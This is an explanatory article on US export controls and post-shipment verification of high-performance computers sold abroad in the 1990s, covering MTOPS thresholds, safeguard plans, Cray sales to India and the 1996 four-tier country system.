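# Post-shipment verification of US high-performance computers exported in the 1990s

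## Why computers were controlled and what a check after export is

Post-shipment verification (PSV) is a visit that government officials make to a foreign buyer after an export to check where the item is and, as far as practical, whether the buyer is using it as declared. In the 1990s the United States tracked high-performance computers (HPCs) this way, as American companies sold growing numbers of them to Russia, China and other countries whose weapons programs worried US officials. A 1997 law required visits for every exported computer above a set speed in about 50 countries. The practice grew out of an older system of export licensing, which was based on a judgment about what a fast computer can do for a weapons designer.

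### The machines and their makers

Around 1990, the word "supercomputer" referred more to a computer's position at the top of the market than to a type of machine. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, cites one definition of a supercomputer as a general-purpose computer that is faster than its commercial competitors and has enough memory for problems of general scientific interest. The American company Cray Research released the first such products in the mid-1970s. The classic design was a single large machine with vector processing, in which one instruction applies the same arithmetic operation to a whole row of numbers.

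By 1992 a rival design had appeared, the massively parallel computer, which divides a calculation among hundreds or thousands of small processors. Goodman, Levin and colleagues (1994), in *High-Performance Computing*, counted more than 300 installed parallel systems from Intel alone, and noted that some parallel machines already matched or beat vector machines. One of the Russian co-authors, Ivan Sofronov, headed computational mathematics at Arzamas-16, the laboratory where the Soviet Union had designed its hydrogen bomb.

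US export rules rated all these computers in MTOPS, millions of theoretical operations per second. Officials calculated the rating from the speed and number of a machine's processors, using a formula called composite theoretical performance (CTP), without having to run a program. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, put the leading machines before the 1990s in the low hundreds of MTOPS. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, cautioned in *Export Controls* (1998) that a higher rating means more raw speed in principle but does not show how fast a given machine will do a given job.

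Few companies could build the fastest computers. A second GAO report from the same month, also entitled *Export Controls* (1998), found that subsidiaries of US manufacturers dominated sales abroad and that their only global competitors were three Japanese companies, including Fujitsu. One German company sold mainly within Europe, and a British one had never sold a system outside the European Union. Russian laboratories that wanted one of the fastest computers had to look abroad, because Russian industry was far behind. It could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, according to Goodman and his American and Russian co-authors, at a time when Western factories were putting well over a million on a chip. Soviet designers had tried to make up for slow components by running many of them in parallel, and Soviet users had tried to do so by writing cleverer programs.

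### What a computer adds to a weapons program

Nuclear weapons designers wanted fast computers because they can learn from simulations some of what they would otherwise learn from test explosions. A designer writes a program, called a code, that calculates how the materials in a warhead move, heat up and react over time. The designer first runs the code on a device that the country has already exploded and compares the result with the measurements. Close agreement gives some reason to trust the code on a modified warhead, or on an old one whose materials have aged, but there is less reason to trust it the more the warhead differs from anything tested. Simulating an explosion in all three dimensions also takes far more computing power than simplifying the problem to one or two.

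A fast computer is therefore of little use without test data. McLoughlin and Fergusson recall that the first atomic weapons were designed with slide rules. A convincing simulation of a modern warhead, however, depends on codes and measurements that only a few countries have and that they keep secret. For a country that has the data, a powerful computer can reduce or eliminate the need for tests and help hide progress that an explosion would reveal. Senator John Glenn, a leading advocate of strict controls, warned in 1989 that a country might acquire an arsenal this way without exploding a device.

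In June 1998 the Energy Department, which runs the American weapons laboratories, finished a country-by-country study of how better computers would help nuclear weapons programs. According to GAO's summary, the effect depends on the complexity of the weapon and, even more, on the quality of the test data. China stood to gain most, particularly under a ban on all nuclear tests. India and Pakistan had just acquired useful data from their tests of May 1998. Russia had less to gain because it had already tested so much, though simulation could still increase its confidence in the reliability of its stockpile. A country starting a nuclear program would probably build simple weapons, for which personal computers are adequate. On this evidence, controls on fast computers could slow the improvement of an existing arsenal but would do little to stop a country from building its first weapon.

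The end of nuclear testing made simulation more valuable to everyone. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear explosions, and the United States itself turned to a large computing program, the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative, to maintain its warheads without testing. American designers had also used fast computers for stealth aircraft, infrared trackers that detect incoming missiles, and rocket motors. The case for controls was weaker for these non-nuclear uses. When GAO asked how particular countries would use HPCs for missiles or for chemical, biological and conventional weapons, officials at the Defense Department and other agencies had no information.

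A 1998 Stanford University study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, set out the premises the policy depended on. Some military problems must be impossible to solve without such computers, or solvable only in a badly degraded form. Some countries of concern must have the scientific and military means to work on those problems. The computers must also have features that make effective control possible.

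Johnston explains that until the middle or late 1980s, supercomputers were hard to acquire and use covertly because they were large, manufacturers built only a few, and owners needed prolonged support from the vendor. The supplier countries also acted together. In 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to coordinate their sales of supercomputers to third countries. The Coordinating Committee on Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), a group of 17 countries allied with Washington, restricted trade with the Soviet bloc and China, and its members could veto one another's sales. CoCom dissolved in March 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, has a common list of controlled goods but no veto, so each government decides alone what to license. As computers became smaller and more common and the allied veto disappeared, US export control came to depend more on what officials could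 find out about each buyer.

### A sale and its vocabulary

A computer used to design warheads can also forecast the weather, simulate car crashes or help find new drugs. Products with both civilian and military uses are called dual-use items. *U.S. Export Policy Toward the PRC* (1999), from the House Select Committee that investigated technology transfers to China, describes the legal basis for controlling them. The Export Administration Act of 1979 put dual-use exports under the Commerce Department, while the State Department licenses weapons under a separate act. The 1979 act lapsed in August 1994, but the President kept its regulations in force under emergency powers.

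Suppose an American manufacturer wants to sell a fast computer to a trading company in Moscow, which will resell it to a university for climate research. The manufacturer is the exporter and the trading company is the importer. The university, which will operate the machine, is the end user, and climate research is the end use. The manufacturer names the importer, end user and end use in an application to the Commerce Department. If officials approve, they issue an export license, which permits only this export and usually carries conditions. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2004), some typical conditions prohibit military use, and others forbid the user to connect the item to a wide-area network without US authorization.

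For a very powerful machine, the university might also have to accept a safeguard plan, which set security conditions such as limits on who could use the computer, logs of what they ran, or inspections. The Russian government might have to supply an end-user certificate naming the end user and the declared use.

A license exception lets an exporter ship without applying for a license if the exporter certifies that the sale meets stated conditions. (Before the Commerce Department rewrote its regulations in the mid-1990s, the equivalent was called a "general license.") One exception covered computers rated above 2,000 and up to 7,000 MTOPS for buyers in China, provided that neither the buyer nor the use was military or connected with nuclear, biological or missile programs. The manufacturer had to judge whether a sale met these conditions, even when the buyer was an unfamiliar institute.

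Diversion is the transfer of an exported item to a user, place or purpose that the US government did not authorize. In the imaginary sale, the trading company might deliver the computer to a weapons laboratory instead of the university. Or the computer might go to the university as promised, and physicists from the laboratory might run their codes on it at night over a network. An official who visits the university can discover the first kind of diversion because the computer will be missing. In the second case, the computer will be where the license says it should be, so confirming its location will not reveal the diversion.

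### Who decided

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (BXA), which became the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2002, received license applications and issued the licenses. The Defense, State and Energy Departments and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which the State Department absorbed in 1999, also reviewed applications. Until late 1995, Commerce chose which ones to send them, based on the type of item and the destination. Defense routinely saw applications for sensitive exports to China and Russia, for instance, and Energy saw those for goods on the international list of nuclear-related items. Several government reviews recorded disputes over applications that Commerce had not shared with the other agencies.

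In December 1995 President Clinton gave all four agencies the right to review any application and cut the maximum time for a decision from 120 to 90 days. A Defense Department team met every morning to review new cases. Commerce also sent every application to export to China to the Central Intelligence Agency, whose analysts helped identify suspicious end users.

None of the five bodies could veto a license. When they disagreed, the case went to an interagency committee, where the chair, a Commerce official, made the decision. An agency that objected could appeal to a higher committee, which voted by majority, then to a board of cabinet members and finally to the President. Only 5 percent of the cases before the first committee went any higher, and according to the House Select Committee, nobody had taken a case to the cabinet board since December 1988. This process gave Commerce, the department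 responsible for promoting exports, the most influence in ordinary cases. In weapons licensing, by contrast, the Defense Department could block a sale.

### Checks before and after shipment

US officials use the term "end-use check" for two kinds of visit to a foreign buyer. A pre-license check takes place while the license application is pending, to find out whether the buyer exists, is what it claims to be and can be trusted. This check can stop a sale. A post-shipment verification takes place after the goods have arrived, which is too late to stop the sale, but the official can inspect the computer and ask what it is being used for.

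The procedure was much the same for both. Commerce cabled the US embassy about the case, and an official there gathered background information on the buyer, visited the premises and interviewed senior staff. The official then cabled back an opinion on the buyer's reliability, and Commerce rated the result favorable or unfavorable. Teams from Washington also made periodic trips. Few checks were done before they became compulsory. GAO reported in 1998 that embassy officials had carried out 20 post-shipment verifications of digital computers over three calendar years, and that special teams had made another 19 visits to HPC sites in 1997.

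By the early 2000s Commerce's own special agents made most of the visits. These criminal investigators can make arrests and execute warrants in the United States, but they may not conduct investigations during a verification abroad. Their guidelines, as GAO described them in 2004, required a visit to the company and treated physically inspecting the goods, or the records showing what had become of them, as the most important duty. The agents had to establish whether the goods were at the site, whether the whole shipment could be accounted for and whether the buyer was using the equipment as the license stated. They also had to note any evasive answers or signs of impropriety.

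US officials have no right to enter a computer room abroad, so they need the consent of the company and, in many countries, of its government. Russia and Hong Kong did not ask for notice of visits, although some Russian government bodies wanted to clear them in advance. China allowed no post-shipment verifications of computers until it reportedly agreed to them in June 1998. Among US allies, Britain, France and Germany did not let US officials carry out the checks, but did the work themselves and passed on the results.

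### Events from 1988 to 2006

- 1988: Congress defined a supercomputer for licensing purposes as a machine capable of 160 million floating-point operations (calculations with decimal numbers) per second, by Johnston's account.
- 1992: The Commerce Department drew the line at 195 MTOPS.
- 1993 to 1994: The Clinton administration announced a new line of 2,000 MTOPS. Japan protested, and the two countries settled on 1,500. CoCom dissolved.
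- January 1996: The United States sorted all countries into four tiers. Tier 3, with about 50 countries including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel, could buy computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS for civilian use without a license.
- 1996 to 1997: American computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute without licenses.
- November 1997: Congress required exporters to give notice of sales above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3 countries, and required Commerce to check every machine after shipment. The regulations followed in February 1998.
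- June and July 1998: China agreed to visits, and an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to violating US export laws and received a fine of $8.5 million.
- 1999 to 2001: President Clinton raised the thresholds repeatedly. By January 2001 a civilian or military buyer in tier 3 could obtain up to 85,000 MTOPS without a license.
- January 2002: President Bush announced a rise from 85,000 to 190,000 MTOPS, a change whose justification GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) examined.
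- May 2003: The House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the 1997 requirements.
- 2004: The United States and China concluded a new arrangement for end-use visits.
- December 2005: The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced MTOPS with a new measure, adjusted peak performance, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson.
- June 2006: GAO reported that the President's justification of the computer threshold did not fully meet the requirements of the 1997 law.

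## Licenses and safeguard plans before 1996

In the late 1980s, US export rules set two performance levels for computers. Companies needed a license for each foreign sale of a computer above the lower level. A computer above the higher level counted as a supercomputer, and many foreign buyers could have one only if they also accepted a safeguard plan. In 1988 the lower level was 12.5 MTOPS for most destinations, according to *High Performance Computers*, by the Select Committee of the US House of Representatives. Both levels rose several times before 1996, and each increase removed more machines from supervision.

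### The supercomputer line and the agreement with Japan

The Supercomputer Safeguard Plan, a 1984 agreement between the United States and Japan, covered sales to every country except those two and Canada. On the American side it consisted of informal guidelines, which manufacturers discussed with an interagency working group under the Commerce Department. According to Johnston, American companies complained that Japan enforced its guidelines less strictly and that Japanese companies therefore sold in markets closed to American ones.

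Informal guidelines worked when the market consisted of a handful of huge machines. In the late 1980s smaller computers began to approach the same speeds, and their makers lobbied for a clear definition of a supercomputer. They also hoped it would stop the Defense Department from interfering when buyers in allied countries resold American desktops and mainframes to the Soviet bloc. In 1988 Congress set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second. In 1990 the Commerce Department replaced this with three levels, 100, 150 and 300 million, and applied the lower ones to countries it considered riskier.

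A revised agreement with Japan then set a single threshold of 195 MTOPS, effective May 1992. (The Select Committee also gives 195 MTOPS as the definition for 1988, perhaps because it restated the older figure in the newer unit.) Manufacturers were pleased with the new threshold for about a year, but by 1993 it covered workstations, the powerful desktop computers that engineers used.

### The end of CoCom

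In May 1991 the members of CoCom, the allied export-control body, lifted controls on many goods that buyers could easily obtain outside the member countries. They judged that the best computers available there reached 26 MTOPS.

In September 1993 the Clinton administration's Trade Promotion Coordinating Committee proposed raising the supercomputer threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS. The change required Japan's consent, and Japan agreed only to 1,500. The Bureau of Export Administration raised the threshold to that level in February 1994 through the rule *Computers* (1994), which kept 2,000 as an American goal. Johnston attributes the lower figure to lobbying by the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, so the proposal may have met resistance within the US government as well as from Japan.

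The February rule also ended special conditions attached to some earlier licenses. If a computer had been exported under such conditions, and the same model could now be exported without an individual license, the exporter and the foreign owner no longer had to observe them. For example, a laboratory with such a computer that had agreed in 1990 to keep logs and admit inspectors could stop doing so in 1994. General limits on resale and on weapons work still applied.

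CoCom closed in March 1994, before its members had agreed on a successor. In April the Commerce Department created a general license called GLX, partly as an interim measure. It let exporters ship computers of up to 1,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries to which CoCom had restricted exports, including China.

The rules remained strict for computers above the supercomputer threshold, and in January 1995 the department sorted buyers by country. Japan could buy any American supercomputer without a license. Exports to ten other allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Australia, needed an individual license. Exports to a third group, which included Austria, Sweden, Switzerland, Mexico, Singapore and South Korea, needed a license and a safeguard plan. For this group, computers of 1,950 MTOPS or more also needed a certificate from the buyer's government.

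Chinese buyers needed a license for any supercomputer, and officials were generally supposed to deny it. Officials had to attach safeguards to any license they did grant. The Select Committee counted 23 computers above 2,000 MTOPS that the government licensed for China between 1994 and 1998, but that period extends past the 1996 reform.

### How a safeguard plan worked

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) contains the fullest list of safeguards. The revisions took effect in January 1996 and replaced a separate section of the rules on supercomputers. The list has 36 conditions, from which officials chose those they wanted for each sale. Plans written before then used an earlier list, so some of the 36 may have been new.

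After the agencies had reviewed a license application, BXA told the exporter which safeguards BXA would require. The buyer signed a plan accepting them, and the export control authority of the buyer's country certified the plan. That authority also promised to tell the United States about any evidence, such as a change of ownership, that the safeguards might be failing. Banks, insurers, airlines with reservation systems and similar businesses could usually expect fewer conditions.

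The exporter had to send the computer to the buyer by the most secure route possible, with an escort or some other form of monitoring, and include only software that the approved work required. The buyer housed the computer in one secure building and provided security staff to guard it around the clock. The exporter stationed its own representatives there, or kept them readily available, to guide the security staff. Only these representatives could see or change the source code of the operating system, the basic software that controls the machine.

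Each user needed an account approved by a committee of technical experts from the buyer's country and the exporting company. At a university, the proposed project first went for review to a panel with a member from every department that used the computer. The security staff issued the passwords, changed them at unpredictable intervals and could refuse one to anyone whose work did not fit the license. Nationals of Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use the computer without American permission, and nobody could run work on their behalf.

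The most demanding conditions applied to the programs. The operating system had to treat every job as either development or production. In development, once the security staff had verified that a program's purpose was allowed, a user could write and correct it, but the staff could inspect it at any time. Production gave the user the full power of the machine. Before a program could run in production, the security staff and the exporter's representatives had to certify that it matched the approved use, and the user could not then alter it without their approval. The system also recorded how each production job behaved so that an inspector could profile it statistically. If a run looked suspicious, the staff could halt it and examine the output.

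The staff inspected the usage logs every day and kept them for at least a year. They wrote a monthly report with the exporter's representatives. An independent consultant audited the use of the computer and the operation of the safeguards every quarter. At least once a year, at short notice, US officials or the exporter's employees could inspect the site, examine stored programs and data, and check the logs and the list of users.

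| Condition | What it controlled | Who carried it out |
|---|---|---|
| Escorted or monitored shipment | Location | Exporter |
| No resale or transfer, even within the country, without BXA's permission | Location | Buyer |
| One secure building | Location | Buyer's security staff |
| Passwords and a ban on certain nationals | Access | Security staff, with the exporter's guidance |
| No outside networks or remote terminals without permission | Access | Buyer |
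| Certification of programs before production runs | Use | Security staff and exporter |
| Daily inspection of logs | Use | Security staff |
| Monthly limit on processor time | Use | Buyer, with BXA's permission to exceed it |
| Quarterly audit | Use | Independent consultant |
| Yearly inspection at short notice | Location and use | US officials or exporter |

Only the conditions on use could catch an authorized user who ran a forbidden program. The logs helped, but a minimal log recorded only who had used the machine, when, and for how much system time. An inspector could see from such a log that a weather group had used twice its normal time one night. To find out what the group had calculated, someone had to read the program and know enough physics to recognize a weapons calculation.

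Much of this work fell to people the buyer employed. The buyer or its government chose the security staff, and the buyer paid the consultant, although both governments had to approve the choice. The exporter's representatives were the outsiders most often on site, and their company wanted to keep its customer. But it also had to report suspected violations to BXA and risked losing the license if the safeguards failed. The exporter did all the maintenance and controlled the few spare parts kept on site, so the US government could punish a violation by cutting off parts. This threat was stronger with the unreliable machines of the 1980s, whose owners depended on the vendor for support.

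BXA estimated that each log took five minutes and each monthly report thirty. The guards, resident engineers and auditor must have cost far more than this paperwork. *Security Safeguard Plans (SSPs)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security, describes a standard plan that the department used after 2006. That plan omits the resident engineers and quarterly auditor, but it retains the inspections and requires the buyer to keep usage data for two years.

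### A weather computer in New Delhi

India wanted a supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. In December 1986, after a year of deadlock, American and Indian negotiators tentatively agreed on safeguards for a $15 million machine, as The Christian Science Monitor reported in *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations*. No country outside the West had bought such a computer before. Some Americans feared that the technology would reach the Soviet Union, which had close relations with India.

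The negotiators needed most of another year to settle which machine India could have. India had asked for the two-processor Cray XMP-24. In October 1987 Washington approved the single-processor XMP-14, at a price of $20 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*. Cray had previously sold this model only to America's Western allies and to the Arabian-American Oil Company. The computer went to the new National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF) in New Delhi. The NCMRWF dates its dedication to 25 March 1989, more than three years after the negotiations began.

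Martin and Raghuram (1996), in *Fray over Cray*, write that the machine was under American security until 1994 and that Washington had barred its use for space and nuclear research. They give no reason why the supervision ended that year. It may have ended because the February rule lifted the special conditions on older and slower computers, which would fit the dates.

One good piece of evidence that the restrictions were enforced comes from the *Times of India*, which reported in May 1992 that scientists had been refused use of the weather computer for urgent calculations on a light combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The newspaper treated the refusal as American high-handedness. Cray cited the same story as proof that its safeguards worked, according to the journalist Stuart Auerbach's *Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (1993).

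The episode partly supports Cray. People with a military project openly asked for time on the machine and did not get it, and a check of the computer's location could not have kept them off it. A forecaster who already had an account and secretly ran a colleague's missile program would have been harder to catch. Detecting that would have depended on inspecting programs and logs, and the newspaper story is not evidence of how well those inspections worked.

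The evidence for China is thinner and partly contradictory. William Schneider, a senior trade official under President Reagan, told a Senate hearing in 1997 that checks on end users had been routine for advanced exports to China in the 1980s. The US House Select Committee found that China had traditionally refused post-shipment visits, although American officials had sought them since the early 1980s. Both statements could be true if Schneider meant checks before a sale, or supervision by the exporter's engineers under the terms of a license. Governments accept a supplier's engineer servicing a machine more easily than a foreign official inspecting it.

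### The machine that never reached Bangalore

India's second attempt to buy a Cray computer failed because agencies in Washington could not agree on safeguards to keep it out of nuclear and missile work. Cray built the $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. According to Auerbach, the agencies argued for two years, until India withdrew in December 1992. Johnston describes a four-year review and dates the sale's collapse to 1993. Nobody else wanted the computer, whose technology was eleven years old, and it stayed in Cray's Wisconsin factory, where engineers used it to test spare parts.

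India spent $10 million on a program to develop its own supercomputers. Within three years its engineers had built the Param, a parallel machine that linked up to 256 small, readily available computers. It cost about $350,000, and the buyers included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. India could use the Param for weapons research without anyone's permission.

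Auerbach reports that the latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the Cray that India had tried to buy. Such comparisons overstate the speed of parallel machines, because linked processors rarely achieve their combined speed on a real problem. A trial of another Indian computer, the Flosolver, better shows what India could do. Its builders ran the weather service's 50,000-line forecasting program on a four-processor version. It took longer than the Cray, and they expected to need eight processors to match it. They put the price at 5 million rupees, against 200 million for the Cray, according to Down To Earth's *Superdoopercomputer at cutprice*.

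Each side in Washington thought the affair proved it right. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade policy for Cray, argued that the government had created a competitor for American companies. Willard Workman of the US Chamber of Commerce called it a "horror story" for both trade and nonproliferation. Gary Milhollin, who directed the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, replied that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. Others who favored strict controls argued that the delay had held back India's covert weapons work, and that no foreign company had taken the sale from Cray, since India could not find an equivalent on the open market.

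The benefit to American security was probably modest, at least with respect to warheads. The Select Committee of the US House of Representatives estimated that a country with one to six tests per type of warhead needs 400 to 1,000 MTOPS to design a rudimentary weapon and 1,000 to 4,000 for an intermediate one. India had conducted one test, in 1974, and the Cray it wanted for Bangalore was probably too slow for an intermediate weapon. Auerbach notes that even the Param, which was 28 times as powerful as the Bangalore Cray, fell far short of Cray's best models. The Select Committee cites a rating of 21,000 MTOPS for the fastest Cray in American defense laboratories in 1995, which would put the Bangalore machine below about 750. The committee's estimates are not strict minimums, because designers can manage with less computing power if they accept cruder results. The Bangalore Cray might have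 mattered more to aircraft and missile engineers, who had tried to use the Cray in New Delhi.

### What the system cost exporters

Manufacturers of smaller computers had a different complaint from Cray's. Luke Alexander of Sun Microsystems, which made workstations, told Congress in May 1994 that his company's products had an average life of 18 months. A review as long as the one for the Bangalore computer would have taken longer than that. A Sun executive had complained the year before that companies in Taiwan and Korea, which were outside CoCom, were taking Sun's customers. The Council on Competitiveness, which favored freer trade, estimated that the controls that remained after the 1993 reforms cost American companies $640 million in sales and 12,240 jobs.

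Strict rules did not always produce careful decisions. In 1988 the government approved the sale of computers to Iraq that Iraqi scientists may later have used to design nuclear weapons, according to a 1994 GAO report that Johnston cites. GAO also found that the Commerce Department had not always sent nuclear-related applications to the Energy Department, as the regulations required. Stephen Bryen, an advocate of tighter controls, told a House committee in September 1993 that governments would have taken more care over Iraq if their licenses had been subject to international review.

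Some experts wanted to relax the licensing rules and keep the monitoring. In 1991 the American and Russian academies of sciences published a joint study of Russia's computer industry, which could not yet make the equivalent of the 386, the processor then in most American desktop computers. The academies recommended freer sales, especially of models that had sold 100,000 units or more, since controlling those was hardly practical. In return, American officials would be able to examine detailed logs of how Russian owners used the computers.

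## The decision to relax controls, 1995 and 1996

In January 1996 the Clinton administration stopped requiring licenses for most exports of high-performance computers. The new rules made exporters responsible for identifying the buyer and recording the sale.

On Clinton's first visit to Silicon Valley after his election, a Silicon Graphics employee challenged him to raise export limits that her company's workstations already exceeded, according to *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995). The study, published by Stanford University, became the main analysis behind the 1996 rules. An interagency group under the National Security Council had asked for it early in 1995, ahead of talks with Japan on the two countries' joint supercomputer controls. The Commerce and Defense Departments sponsored the work, which had to be done in about three months.

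### Which computers were beyond control

Goodman and his co-authors derived two bounds for a licensing threshold from the three premises of computer controls (military need, capable adversaries and effective control). The lower bound was the speed of the fastest computer that a country of concern could get anyway, because its own engineers built it or because Western companies sold it too widely to track. A threshold below that speed would burden companies without stopping anyone. The upper bound was the speed needed by the least demanding military application that required a faster computer than this. A threshold above that level would let companies export computers suitable for that application without a license.

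The lower bound depended on which Western computers were "uncontrollable". The authors treated this as a matter of degree, which depended partly on how much expense governments and companies would tolerate. They considered six features of a product:

- **Size.** Small computers are easy to move and need no special cooling or power supply.
- **Age.** Owners replace old computers and resell them. One manufacturer said that customers removed half of its systems within four years.
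- **Scalability.** The owner of a scalable computer can make it faster by adding processors, often without the manufacturer's help or knowledge.
- **Number sold.** Companies' estimates of when tracking became difficult ranged from about 200 units to several thousand.
- **Sales channels.** When dealers and resellers handle a sale, no single company follows the computer from the factory to the user.
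- **Entry price.** Many universities and corporate departments could buy a system that cost less than about half a million dollars.

Silicon Graphics' Challenge computers were among the fastest that the authors considered uncontrollable in mid-1995. In 1994, a version with two processors had cost $128,000 and the full version with 18 processors $1.2 million. Customers had installed several thousand Challenge machines. The company was confident that it still knew where nearly all of them were, but it could not know how many processors each one now contained, and therefore which ones had passed a licensing threshold.

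Goodman and colleagues used such products to put the lower bound at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They assumed that a model could no longer be controlled about two years after its first shipment, once many customers owned one and a second-hand market had formed. They could therefore use models that had just come onto the market to forecast that the bound would reach about 7,500 MTOPS by late 1996 or 1997 and pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. (Later government accounts give the forecast as 7,000 by 1997.) Stanford's published abstract of *Building on the Basics* treats as established fact that some computers cannot be effectively controlled, but the study itself describes controllability as partly subjective.

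The estimate mostly left out clusters, which are groups of workstations linked by an ordinary network to work on one problem. Nobody could control the parts of a cluster, but its network was 10 to 100 times worse at moving data than the connections inside an integrated machine. Clusters therefore did well mainly on problems that divide into nearly independent pieces.

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that advises the Defense Department, examined clusters of linked computers in August 1995. According to the Select Committee of the United States House of Representatives, the institute's experts thought buyers could partly get around restrictions on machines of 10,000 to 20,000 MTOPS by combining slower ones. After six months to a year of work, a user who linked computers with a total rating of 40,000 to 80,000 MTOPS might match a single 20,000-MTOPS machine on a particular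 problem, losing half to three quarters of the nominal speed. The institute supplied only four articles to support its conclusions and had kept no other documentation.

For the upper bound, the Stanford study reviewed data on about 700 Defense Department applications, but there was time to interview only a small fraction of the teams about the least powerful computer they could use. One group of research and development applications began at roughly 7,000 MTOPS. A group of military operations, including battlefield surveillance and defense against anti-ship missiles, began at 10,000. In mid-1995 a defensible threshold therefore lay between about 5,000 and 7,000 MTOPS. The study forecast that computers fast enough for the research group would be beyond control within about two years, and it recommended a review at least every twelve months.

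### The four tiers

President Clinton announced the new policy in October 1995, a month before the study *Building on the Basics* was published. According to a Georgia Tech catalog entry, the study provided much of the basis for his announcement and for a renegotiated agreement with Japan.

William Reinsch, the Under Secretary of Commerce in charge of export controls, testified in September 1998 that the levels Clinton adopted came from the Defense Department. His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *GAO Report on High Performance Computers* (1999). Reinsch said that the Pentagon depended increasingly on commercial computers but accounted for less than 10 percent of the manufacturers' business. The companies paid for research out of their export earnings, so the Pentagon wanted them to export successfully. The National Security Agency, which had once reviewed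 license applications for fast computers, had left the debate by 1995 out of concern for the industry's health.

The January 1996 rule sorted countries into four tiers. Defense officials assigned each country to a tier based on its weapons programs, membership in nonproliferation agreements, quality of export controls, relations with the United States, licensing history, and any United Nations sanctions. One ranking they used put China at the highest level of proliferation risk, but they placed it in tier 3 rather than tier 4, which was for countries under a near-total embargo.

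| Tier | Countries | Exports without a license | Exports that needed a license |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28, including Western Europe, Japan, Canada and Australia | All computers | None |
| 2 | 106, including Latin America, South Korea, Poland and South Africa | Up to 10,000 MTOPS | Above 10,000 MTOPS, with possible safeguards above 20,000 |
| 3 | 50, including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel | Up to 2,000 MTOPS for any buyer, and up to 7,000 for civilian buyers and uses | Above 2,000 MTOPS for military or proliferation-related buyers or uses, and above 7,000 for everyone, with possible safeguards above 10,000 |
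| 4 | Cuba, Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Sudan and Syria | Almost none | Nearly all, with a presumption of denial |

Tier 3 had two thresholds, so whether a computer between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS needed a license depended on the customer. An American company could ship a 5,000-MTOPS machine to a Chinese bank without a license but needed one to ship it to a naval research institute. Under a separate program, the government could block a computer of any speed if it learned that the machine was going to a "proliferation-related" project, meaning one connected with missiles or with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

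The 7,000 MTOPS figure matches the point where the research applications in the Stanford study began. The 2,000 MTOPS figure is harder to explain, because if machines of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable, officials could hardly expect to keep a 2,000 MTOPS machine from a foreign army. They could not give GAO a reason for the number or any document showing how they had chosen it. A low limit may still have been useful for punishing companies that knowingly sold to weapons laboratories, even if it could not stop every sale.

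Hong Kong was in tier 2, although it was due to return to Chinese rule in July 1997. It received 82 American HPCs in fiscal years 1996 and 1997, and mainland China received 77. GAO warned of a risk if Hong Kong's export controls lost their independence from Beijing.

### The exporter as judge of the buyer

Before 1996, a company that wanted to sell a 3,000-MTOPS computer to China applied for a license, and government officials investigated the buyer. Under the new rules, the company investigated the buyer itself. It had to determine the computer's MTOPS rating and whether the buyer or the intended use was military or connected with proliferation. It applied for a license only if its findings meant that one was required. For each computer above 2,000 MTOPS, it also had to record the shipment date, the end user, the end use and every intermediary, and it reported unlicensed exports to the Commerce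 Department quarterly.

The department published a guide to warning signs and invited companies to call when in doubt. But officials and people in the industry told GAO that companies lacked the information to tell civilian from military buyers in some tier 3 countries, particularly China. Some of that information was available only to the government.

The regulations also forbade a company to export an item without a license if it knew that the buyer would use the item, directly or indirectly, for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons. According to the Select Committee, "knowledge" included awareness of a high probability of such use. Investigators could infer knowledge if a company had consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them. To prove a violation of this rule, investigators who found an American computer in a weapons laboratory therefore also needed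 evidence of what the seller's staff had known or chosen not to find out. Sales to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory and a Chinese military institute soon tested the system's reliance on exporters' judgment.

The sales records were often too poor to settle such questions. GAO found that one company had named a single intermediary in its reports, although it used several resellers whose customers it did not know. Another submitted statements from its resellers instead of from the actual users, and listed the end use of several computers as "resale". A third required its resellers by contract to identify the final customer, so better records were possible.

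The government now reviewed far fewer sales. The Commerce Department approved 395 license applications for HPCs and denied one in fiscal year 1995, but approved 42 and denied six in 1997. Meanwhile, GAO's count of exported HPCs rose from 301 in fiscal 1995 to 3,330 in fiscal 1997, though it took the first number from licenses and the second from companies' reports. Almost 96 percent of the HPCs exported in the first two years needed no license. Most went to allies, and tier 3 countries received 220 of the 3,967 machines shipped between January 1996 and September 1997.

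### How much computing military work needed

A diverted computer of 2,000 to 7,000 MTOPS would matter only if it could do military work that the buyer's existing machines could not. The Select Committee published a count of Defense Department applications, grouped by the speed of the computers that ran them.

| Computer speed (MTOPS) | License needed for a civilian buyer in tier 3? | Number of US defense applications |
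|---|---|---|
| Under 2,000 | No | 61 |
| 2,000–7,000 | No | 24 |
| 7,000–10,000 | Yes | 8 |
| 10,000–20,000 | Yes | 30 |
| 20,000–30,000 | Yes | 47 |
| Over 30,000 | Yes | 22 |

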